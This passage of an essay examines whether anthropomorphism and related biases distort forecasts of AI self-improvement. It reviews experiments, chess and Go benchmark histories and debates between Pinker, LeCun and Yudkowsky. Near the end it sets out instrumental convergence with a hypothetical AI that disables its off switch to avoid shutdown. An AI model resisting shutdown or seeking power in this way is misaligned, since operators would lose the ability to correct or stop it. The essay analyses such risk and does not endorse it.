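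He used the example to warn that people can build a technical argument around a conclusion they first reached by picturing a human. Some doubters may well have done this, but their arguments could still be sound. The only way to find out is to look for a faulty step, as Yudkowsky did with the artist's argument.

Some biologists have made this kind of error. Before 1966, they believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In his essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky contrasts this belief with an experiment by Michael J. Wade, who created in the laboratory the very unusual conditions under which natural selection acts on whole groups. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their breeding. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists had predicted the solution a decent person would choose.

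People make a similar error about AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. The same people then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they themselves had.

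He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one equation. With different letters and slightly rearranged, it is

predicted AI choice = *H* + *u* × (*A* − *H*) + *s* × (*P* − *H*)

where *H* is the average human choice, *A* is the AI's actual choice and *P* is the choice of the person making the prediction. The number *u* is the share of the gap between AI and humans that people anticipate, and *s* is how far they project their own tastes. A perfect predictor has *u* = 1 and *s* = 0. Suppose that the average person would put $40 out of $100 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $80, and the predictor $60. With *u* and *s* both at ¼, the prediction is 40 + 10 + 5 = $55. In the experiment, average predictions were nearer to the human choice than to the AI's, so *u* was below ½.

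He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used generative AI more made better predictions or projected themselves onto the AI much less. People projected themselves onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people, but they predicted other people considerably more accurately, presumably because other people really are similar to them.

This experiment meets two parts of the test for a bias, at least for economic choices, because the predictions can be checked against GPT-4o's actual choices and the error is in judgements about an AI. But it concerns what AI will choose, not how fast AI will improve. Someone who wrongly expects AI to share human values might worry too little about an intelligence explosion while fully expecting one. Perhaps some people also imagine that an AI would get bored of improving itself, or be content with what it had. But recursive self-improvement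 doesn't require the AI to want to improve itself, as long as the company that runs it keeps assigning it the work.

### Giving the AI a human pace

Assumptions about pace bear much more directly on an intelligence explosion. Human researchers don't think twice as fast after helping to design a better machine. Someone who pictures each generation of AI as another team of people will therefore tend to expect each to take about as long as the last, which puts *q* close to 1. This is separate from how well people extrapolate growth, because someone who handles compound growth perfectly will still get the wrong answer from the wrong *q*.

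The closest experiment is in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996), which mainly studied how students think about God but also gave 15 students stories about a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp. The students first heard a description of Uncomp twice. In the description, Uncomp consists of microscopic sensors and effectors that cover every square centimetre of the Earth. It has no central processor or moving parts, and it can do many different things in many places at the same time. Fourteen of the 15 students then answered every question correctly in a quiz about the description.

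The students then listened to eight short stories and reported whether each one contained certain pieces of information. In one story, a boy traps his leg in a river and calls for help while Uncomp is handling a call elsewhere in the world. The story does not mention whether Uncomp finished with the other call first. Someone who pictures Uncomp as a person might assume that it did, and then misremember the assumption as part of the story. The students correctly answered 81.5% of the questions about plain facts, but only 49.1% of those that tested whether they had given Uncomp human limits. Some remembered it moving, although they had just been told that it couldn't.

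Yudkowsky cites this as showing that people visualise an AI as human-like even when they consciously believe that it isn't. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the students had to answer "yes" or "no". Students who were merely confused about Uncomp and guessed would also have scored about 50%. Barrett and Keil suggested that the concept may have been too new and complicated for the students to apply, and that they may have fallen back on a human-like picture because it was easier.

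The evidence about God is stronger. In that version of the experiment, students scored 38.8% on the corresponding questions, significantly worse than guessing, even though nearly all who filled in a questionnaire agreed that God can do several mental activities at once. Another 15 students, who first answered questions about their beliefs, such as whether God can do more than one thing at a time, scored 47.3%. Changing how people thought therefore reduced the error, which is the third kind of evidence the test for a bias requires. But Barrett and Keil did not try a similar reminder with Uncomp.

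Heiphetz and colleagues (2015) reviewed later research on how people think about God's mind and described the same gap between what adults say they believe and how they respond when not asked directly. One of the three explanations they suggested is that people start from a human mind and adjust too little. If people do the same with AI, they might agree that thousands of copies of an AI could run day and night, but still make their own plans as if the AI were one diligent employee.

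That would lead people to underestimate AI, but it remains a conjecture. Barrett and Keil measured how students filled gaps in a story. They didn't ask how much Uncomp could achieve in a year or how quickly it could design a successor. A person can also accept that AI thinks very fast and still put *q* near 1, because experiments take time and chip factories take years to build. METR's forecasters gave only a probability, which doesn't show whether they had imagined slow researchers or slow experiments.

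### Kasparov and the missing faculty

Other doubters say that because AI is nothing like a person, it will never be able to do what people do. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must be as rigid, literal and uncreative as a stereotypical machine.

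Their main example is Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer told him that computers had beaten two top grandmasters and asked whether one would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that intelligence includes intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could see a machine writing a novel or poetry.

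On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he might have played the move himself, but had thought a computer never would, because it couldn't "see" the long-term effects of changes in pawn structure. He lost the game but won the match, mostly by avoiding positions that gave Deep Blue something concrete to calculate towards. He concluded that he had "a few years left", but Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

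Deep Blue did lack the intuition that Kasparov had in mind. It searched a vast number of continuations and scored the resulting positions with a fairly simple formula. If a weak pawn led to a loss several moves later, the search would find the loss, so Deep Blue could exploit the weakness without any general understanding of pawn structure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kasparov had imagined a human player with the creative parts removed. They compare this to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

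This is fairly good evidence of bias for an anecdote. The 1997 match proved the 1989 prediction wrong. By his own account, Kasparov had relied on a belief about what computers could not do, and after he saw the pawn sacrifice, he changed his forecast from never to a few years. But he is only one person, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose him because he turned out to be wrong. They also acknowledge that they are guessing at what he thought in 1989. A champion has other reasons to deny that a machine might beat him. Simon and Newell made the opposite mistake about chess when they predicted a computer champion too early.

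Kasparov, too, was partly right about chess computers. His view that Deep Blue drifted when it had no concrete goal helped him win in 1996. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the best current programs, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and that they play worse without the network. Something like intuition helps at chess, but Deep Blue could beat Kasparov without it.

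A similar argument about recursive self-improvement would be that AI lacks the originality or judgement to do AI research, so the loop can never start. To call this a bias, one has to show that a machine could do the research without those qualities or could acquire them, and psychology can't show either. Chess programs could replace judgement with brute-force search because the rules are fixed and checking a continuation takes very little computation. Checking a research idea can take weeks and a lot of computing power, so search may be a much poorer substitute for judgement in research. AI might also acquire the judgement itself, as Stockfish acquired something like Kasparov's feel for pawns.

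Experiments don't show that people generally underestimate AI's abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants overestimated how well AI agents would perform relative to themselves. They also expected the agents' different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. He et al. describe two related experiments from 2024. Vafa and colleagues showed people how a human or a language model had performed on one task and asked them to predict performance on another. People's predictions were good for humans but poor for language models. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect tasks that are difficult for humans to be difficult for language models too.

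Treating an AI like a person can lead people to either underestimate or overestimate its abilities. Someone who sees it fail at a question that a child could answer may decide that it can't do research, while someone who sees it solve an olympiad problem may assume that it can do anything easier, including a programmer's everyday work. Which error a person makes probably depends a good deal on which result they see. Yudkowsky suggested that anthropomorphism had contributed to AI's embarrassing history because it led people to believe too easily that they knew what a given program would achieve.

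### Too human or not human enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who see AI as too human and people who see it as not human enough are making the same mistake, which is to believe that "If a mind works at all, then it must work like a human." Someone who believes this will conclude that an AI is human-like if they see that it works, and that it can't work if they see that it isn't human-like. Each inference is the contrapositive of the other, so one belief could produce both, even though an explanation that covers both groups might seem able to explain anything.

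This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. If doubters who compare AI to a person are anthropomorphising, and doubters who stress the differences are mechanomorphising, then anyone who mentions human-likeness can be accused of one or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares even place Kasparov under both headings, because they end by describing his mistake as anthropomorphism "with an extra step". They are fair enough to apply the same labels to arguments that favour their own side, though this doesn't make the explanation any easier to test. They reject the idea that AIs would take revenge for unpaid work, because it assumes human emotions, and the idea that an AI would blindly follow an instruction until everyone was dead, because it assumes a mindless machine.

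If this explanation is right, people who picture AI as rigid machinery should doubt that it will ever be able to do AI research. People who picture it as a person should find that easier to believe, but should expect research to continue at roughly a human pace. A survey could test this by asking how human-like respondents expect advanced AI to be, when they think it will be able to do AI research, and how much faster progress would be after that. If the answers about human-likeness had no relation to the other two, or the opposite relation, the explanation would be wrong.

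No published experiment seems to have measured whether anthropomorphism, or its opposite, changes how likely people think rapid self-improvement is, so the claim that it does still rests on argument and on anecdotes like Kasparov's. Psychologists already have most of the tools for such an experiment. *Who Sees Human?* provides a measure of how strongly individuals tend to anthropomorphise. Waytz and colleagues increased the tendency by making an agent seem unpredictable, and Barrett and Keil reduced it with a few minutes of questions. The result isn't obvious. *Who Sees Human?* reports that the tendency also predicts how much trust and responsibility people give to an agent, so people who anthropomorphise more may expect more of AI rather than less.

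## Judging intelligence by the human range

Even people who don't picture an AI as a person may measure it against people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that we treat the *human range*, the span of ability from weak human performance to the best, as if it were nearly the whole scale of intelligence. An AI then seems to make no progress while it is below that range and to improve suddenly when it passes through it.

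### The village idiot and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He thinks we do this because we only deal socially with other humans. He prefers a line that extends far to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost at the same point. He puts those two close together because they have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both.

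Bostrom turned the picture into a forecast in a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match the village idiot. But "a few moments later", he said, "we are beyond Ed Witten", the theoretical physicist.

The evidence that people use the everyday scale is thin and anecdotal. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's diagram and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right", though he may have been thinking of achievements rather than intelligence. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, had noticed academics spacing everyone evenly from mouse to professor and putting Einstein beyond even a technologically enhanced human. Yudkowsky traced his own picture to the science fiction he read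 at twelve, which featured brains the size of planets. He admitted that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a mouse has 100 points of intelligence, a chimpanzee 400, the village idiot 500 and Einstein 510. AI starts at zero and gains 20 points a year, and people track its progress with a test on which the village idiot scores 0% and Einstein 100%.

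| Year | Points | Score on the human test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 (mouse) | 0% |
| 20 | 400 (chimpanzee) | 0% |
| 25 | 500 (village idiot) | 0% |
| 25¼ | 505 | 50% |
| 25½ | 510 (Einstein) | 100% |
| 30 | 600 | 100% |

Although the AI's progress never speeds up, anyone who watches only the test sees 25 years of failure, followed by complete success within six months. By year 30, the AI is 90 points above Einstein, a gap nine times the width of the human range, and the test can no longer measure its improvement.

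The time an AI takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress, here 10 / 20 = half a year. If Einstein scored 900 points instead, the crossing would take 20 years. The writer Scott Alexander used a wide range like this in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) to illustrate a slow takeoff. On his invented scale, rats have 10 points, the village idiot 60 and Einstein 200, so an AI progressing steadily would take almost three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from a rat to the village idiot.

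The example involves no recursive self-improvement, since scores rise by the same 20 points every year. The speed at which AI passes the human range therefore doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is happening. If the range is narrow, people may get little warning, because AI could go from useless at AI research to better than every researcher in a short time. Someone who judged by the human test in year 24 would then badly underestimate what was about to happen.

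### What "close together" means

Whether Einstein and the village idiot are close together depends on the measure used, such as the number of neurons. According to tickybob, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the standard deviation of cortical neuron counts among humans is 10% to 17%. A person two standard deviations above the average would then have 1.5 to 2 times as many as a person two below. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so the human range on this measure is tiny by comparison.

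Brain volume, however, suggests that the human range is almost as wide as the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the largest is 550 smaller than the smallest in the sample. The post also compares encephalization quotients, which adjust brain size for body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (five times against three) but smaller as a difference (2 against 5).

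Yudkowsky's list of brain parts doesn't settle the matter either, because minds can share all these parts and still differ enormously. In a comment meant to support the essay, a reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where it first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yet Bostrom forecasts that getting from a mouse's intelligence to a human's will take decades of engineering.

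Forecasting AI requires a different measure, which is how much effort it takes to build a machine that performs at a given level. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes this effort from performance itself. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, had called the argument from similar brains "superficially plausible" in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She objected that people may vary in ability mainly because of harmful mutations. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes some, and the balance determines how much people differ. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, however hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. We would therefore see similar brains with very different abilities whether improving on Einstein was easy or hard. AI Impacts concludes that the human range looks large compared with the space below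 it, at least on tasks people care about, and that we can infer hardly anything about the pace of AI.

### How long machines took to cross

Past crossings are better evidence than brains, because they show how long the engineering took. AI Impacts collected several in 2020.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) to superhuman (2006) | about 49 years |
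| Go | beginner (before 1987) to superhuman (2017) | more than 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories) | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The chess figures use Elo ratings, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) explains that Deep Blue's victory in 1997 doesn't mark the end of the crossing, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Rybka was the first program rated higher than any human, with 2902 in 2006, when Kasparov had 2851. The starting date is less certain, because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a program at about 800 points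 in 1957, and AI Impacts couldn't find his sources. But even if the graph is wrong by a decade or two, the crossing took decades.

From 1957 to 2006, the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year. From 2006 to 2020 it gained about 47 a year, reaching 3558. Humans and programs mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable, but the pace doesn't seem to have changed dramatically when programs passed the best human.

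How quickly AI appears to have crossed the human range in Go depends on the starting point. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. According to the FAQ, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Alexander had used those six months as evidence that AI crosses the human range quickly. After reading Grace's work, he called her data "overall very convincing", because Go programs had been improving since long before 2015. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. She bases the skill levels of early programs on informed guesses, since Go programs seldom played in human tournaments.

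So the human range isn't narrow on every task. But board games are an odd test of Yudkowsky's claim because they have almost no room below the human range. The 1957 program, the first that could play a complete game of chess, already played like a human beginner, and Alexander suggests that the worst human players are about as bad as possible. A wide human range in chess therefore doesn't tell us much about general ability, where Yudkowsky's claim allows a great deal of room below humans, including for animals such as mice.

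AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image recognition programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. This fits the idea of a narrow human range much better, but the result covers only sorting photographs from one collection. According to AIhub, an AI research news site, people still outperformed such models in real applications despite the models' good scores.

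Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that the time was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's 2024 models. He conceded nothing about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's, and the time AI takes to cross the human range is not evidence about that.

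### Two fast rises in 2025 and 2026

Recent scores have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), using the same connecting software for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with other software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with the earlier scores.

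FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first score was on a set of 50 problems and the second on a set of 43, after Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, because the number of problems solved went from two or three to 42.

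These rises took about six months and 14 months, compared with 49 years for chess, but they don't cover the same range of ability. Researchers write new benchmarks around what current AI cannot do, so the record starts shortly before scores rise steeply, as if someone had begun following Go in 2015. Most people would solve no Tier 4 problems, so the test covers only the top of the human range in mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of Bostrom's forecast, since ordinary people can solve its puzzles. But that doesn't show how a weak human solver would score, or when AI passed that level.

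AI may also cross the human range quickly because progress is fast, rather than because the range is narrow. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing, and nobody spent anything like that on chess programs in the 1970s. If we know neither the width of the range nor the speed of progress, the crossing time gives us only the ratio of the two. That ratio may be enough to forecast the next few years if the speed holds.

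### Whether there is a scale at all

Some critics think intelligence has no single scale. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of nuts, which no person could do, and pocket calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, argued in the same year that every intelligence is specialised for certain problems and surroundings. This was one of his arguments against an intelligence explosion.

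This objection applies to believers' forecasts as well as their diagrams. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, points out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a vertical axis that ranks intelligences. If intelligences can't be ranked, whatever is growing exponentially isn't intelligence.

Even on a single task, progress can look different depending on how it is measured. A post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2018) describes how AI error rates tend to fall exponentially, pass the constant human error rate, and keep falling. Suppose an AI gets 20% of images wrong, its error rate halves every year, and people get 5% wrong. The AI's error rate runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25%, matching the human rate after two years, while its accuracy runs 80, 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75%. Progress looks steady when measured by the error rate, which halves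 every year, but seems to slow when measured by accuracy, because each year's gain is smaller than the last.

The usual reply is that a rough composite of many abilities is enough. Such a composite can show that AI is improving, but it can't always show when AI reaches "human level", because the answer can depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose that an AI scores 95 at writing code and 20 at choosing which experiment to run, while a human researcher scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the AI averages 57.5 and the researcher 55. If choosing experiments counts double, the AI averages 45 and the researcher about 57. If the next model scores 97 and 30, it is better than the last one under any weighting because it improved at both tasks, but whether it has passed the researcher still depends on the weights.

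Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's newer blog, debated how much this reply proves. One agreed that philosophical doubts about the word "intelligence" are a bad reason to deny that AI can improve, but thought this showed only that intelligence could increase, not that there would be an intelligence explosion. Another answered that if AI systems improve at a rate proportional to the intelligence applied to them, growth will be exponential for a while once they work on themselves. This follows mathematically, but it assumes Chalmers' proportionality thesis, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

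### Uneven abilities

Alexander suggested that a machine may take years to cross the human range because it is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so its average performance stays within the range. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars already had better reflexes than human drivers but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people could still beat chess programs at certain parts of the game. He found this explanation incomplete, since it would be surprising for such uneven machines to average out within the human range so often.

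If an AI's abilities are uneven, it may not pass the levels of the village idiot and Einstein in order. A model might prove a theorem that few mathematicians could and still fail at an office task that a clerk does easily. A doubter who waits for AI to resemble a competent person in every respect may miss the start of recursive self-improvement, because AI can speed up parts of AI research while still incompetent at other tasks.

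But a believer can't infer from a superhuman score in mathematics that AI will at once surpass humans in the rest of research. If a research project has four stages of equal length and AI completes three of them instantly, the project becomes only four times faster until AI can also do the fourth. The feedback loop depends on how wide the human range is in the slowest part of AI research, which none of these benchmarks measures directly.

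Alexander also considered that the human range might be vast, perhaps as wide as the gap between a mouse and an average person. AI that improved steadily would then take a long time to cross it in fields like scientific planning. He didn't find this entirely reassuring, because if evolution went from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. A wide human range would therefore suggest a slower crossing, but not necessarily a weaker intelligence explosion afterwards.

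### Changing what counts

People may also raise their standard for intelligence as machines improve. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit when he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In the earlier example, if people raise the top and bottom of the test by 20 points every year, an AI that gains 20 points a year will keep the same score.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested something similar in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people think only humans have, such as personality or beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, where Monin works, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, with a small gap for the shared attributes and a large one for the distinctively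 human ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Compared with people who had read about trees, those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, including morality and relationships, as more essential.

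Because the two groups read different articles and were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that news about AI can change people's standards, at least for a few minutes. But the question was about being human rather than being intelligent, and someone can call relationships essential to being human while expecting machines to outdo every scientist. Santoro and Monin also measured the reaction to only one article. In their post for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they leave open whether people who use AI every day will stop feeling threatened or will keep finding new ways to set humans apart.

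People can also change a definition because they have learned something. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of intelligence. Rejecting a test is more suspicious when someone names it in advance, sees an AI pass it, and doesn't say what it failed to measure. Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns new skills, years before the recent ARC scores, so he can consistently say that a high score at great expense isn't enough.

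Rapid self-improvement depends less on whether people call AI intelligent than on the work it does. Someone who refuses to call any AI intelligent could still correctly forecast how much research it will do. To show that shifting definitions cause people to underestimate the prospect of rapid self-improvement, researchers would have to repeat Santoro and Monin's experiment and also ask participants how much they expect AI to speed up its own development.

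## Whether a human-like picture of AI lowers or raises fear of it

Yudkowsky blamed anthropomorphism for making people too calm about AI, but some prominent sceptics think it makes them too frightened. These sceptics think people who warn about AI are anthropomorphising it by expecting a clever machine to want what ambitious people want.

Both charges could be right. The same person might expect too little of AI because they imagine it working at a human researcher's pace, and also fear it for the wrong reason because they imagine it with a tyrant's motives. The charges also bear on different claims, since pace affects whether there will be an intelligence explosion and motives mainly affect whether one would be dangerous.

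### The drive to dominate

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who expect a superintelligent machine to depose its masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and argued that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human despots, in his account, got their goals from natural selection, which shaped the hormones and brains of one species of primate. Pinker found it telling that few of the people who fear a machine takeover imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve any problem but with no wish to dominate anyone.

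Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Intelligence helped those ancestors gain rank, which helped them reproduce. But in LeCun and Zador's view, intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. They argue that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

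Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, an essay by a psychologist, offers another reason the fear feels so convincing. Before there were laws and courts, unfamiliar people were often dangerous, so it was safer to be wary of any sign of them, such as footprints or an abandoned camp, and warier still if the signs pointed to a more capable group. An unknown mind more capable than any human would trigger this wariness very strongly. The essay compares AI to ghosts and aliens, which people also tend to assume are hostile. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reports that LeCun partly blames *The Terminator* and similar films for teaching people to expect hostile machines.

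Yudkowsky also used an alien example, pointing to magazine artists who depicted a giant insect as attracted to women. The Quillette essay criticizes people for assuming that aliens would want to conquer territory. Both are reasonable warnings against projecting our motives onto other minds, but neither establishes what motives an AI will have.

The sceptics inferred their charge from evolution and animal behaviour, so by the test for a bias it starts out no better supported than Yudkowsky's. None of these essays reports whether people who worry about AI really picture a rival primate. The animal comparisons show that intelligence and aggression don't always occur together, but the peacefulness of pandas is weak evidence of how a system will behave when a company has trained it to get results.

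### Words that promise too much

People can also exaggerate what a machine can do by describing it in human terms. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies that can make AI researchers overconfident. One is the lure of "wishful mnemonics", a phrase Drew McDermott coined in 1976. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's complaint that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it understands anything.

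*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, gives one of Mitchell's examples, a program that extracts facts from documents. It seems natural to call this "reading", but the word can easily lead people to believe that the program does much the same as a human reader, and so to credit it with abilities that nobody has tested. According to Discover magazine, Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks named after human skills.

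This bears more directly on recursive self-improvement than the argument about dominance does. If a company calls its program an "AI researcher", people may assume that it can choose a promising question or notice when an experiment has gone wrong. If it can't, those stages will limit the speed of the whole project, and the name makes this easy to miss. McDermott's remedy works here too. The company could call the program G0034 and measure how much sooner the research gets done.

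In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder than many people expected. Her list is now partly out of date, because conversational companions became an ordinary consumer product soon afterwards. Experts' forecasts of benchmark scores have also tended to be too low in recent years, so flattering names don't seem to have made experts expect scores that were too high. But Mitchell objects to what people infer from a high score, and even accurate forecasts of scores wouldn't answer that objection.

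### Danger without a drive

McDermott's other example of a misleading name was GOAL, and the usual reply to Pinker and LeCun depends on what "goal" means. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the two sceptics that an intelligent machine needn't have human emotions. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that Deep Blue had no passion for chess or desire to be the best, yet behaved as though it wanted to win, because it searched for winning moves. The following argument assumes only that an AI has a goal in this sense.

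1. The AI chooses its actions by how well they bring about some outcome.
2. Whatever the outcome is, a few things nearly always help, such as staying switched on and having more money or computing power.
3. So the AI will try to get those things, unless something in its goals or training counts against it.

Writers on AI risk call this *instrumental convergence*, because systems with very different final goals converge on the same useful subgoals. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if it leaves the switch alone and 90% if it disables it. A system that ranks actions only by the chance of completing the task will disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct. If its training has also attached a penalty to disabling the switch that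 outweighs the 18-point gain, it will leave the switch alone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect harm to come from indifference, with people dying as a side effect of the AI's plans or as a step in them.

Pinker has engaged with this argument to some extent, although critics, including commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, complain that he never has. In 2015 he described an AI so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it would disregard human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do for table saws and food processors. He later added, in a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, that a system which pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would put it in charge of anything.

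This answer is weaker than it looks because it describes the feared AI as "oblivious", while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to know exactly what people want and worry that it won't care. Pinker himself says that goals are separate from intelligence, so intelligence can't guarantee that a machine has good goals. His answer then depends on the engineering claim that people will manage to give AI the goals they intend. LeCun relies on the same claim when he says that AI will serve the goals we set. A commenter on *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* reads LeCun as expecting to find problems by tinkering and fix them as they arise, whereas Russell, a computer scientist who is more worried about AI, wants a theory that future work can rely on.

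Engineers can fix problems as they arise only if they have enough time, as Pinker recognised. He wrote that the worry assumes AI will arrive "faster than we can design fail-safe precautions", and replied that progress was "hype-defyingly slow", with human-level AI still 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been. His reassurance about danger is therefore partly a forecast about speed, so it can't be used as evidence for that forecast. Part of the forecast has already gone wrong. He thought nobody would ever have a sustained economic motive to build machines that match the human mind, but AI companies' spending on computing suggests otherwise.

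The argument from useful subgoals also has gaps. Its first step assumes that an AI plans towards outcomes in the world, and some experts doubt that this is the right way to think of AI. A program that answers a question and stops has little use for money or power. The second step shows that power would be useful, but not that it would be worth the effort and risk of getting it. If the chance of a shutdown in the example were 0.1% instead of 20%, disabling the switch would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the AI's chance of success, and even a small risk of the attempt backfiring would outweigh that gain. The argument is strongest for systems with ambitious, long-running goals, and an AI that a company has told to keep improving AI might well be one of them.

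### Agency and experience

If the sceptics are right about the psychology, people who see more of a human mind in AI should find it more threatening. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds to things distinguish *agency*, the capacity to plan, decide and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. The fear that Pinker and LeCun describe is mostly about agency. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) similarly concluded that people fear a machine's desires more than its intelligence.

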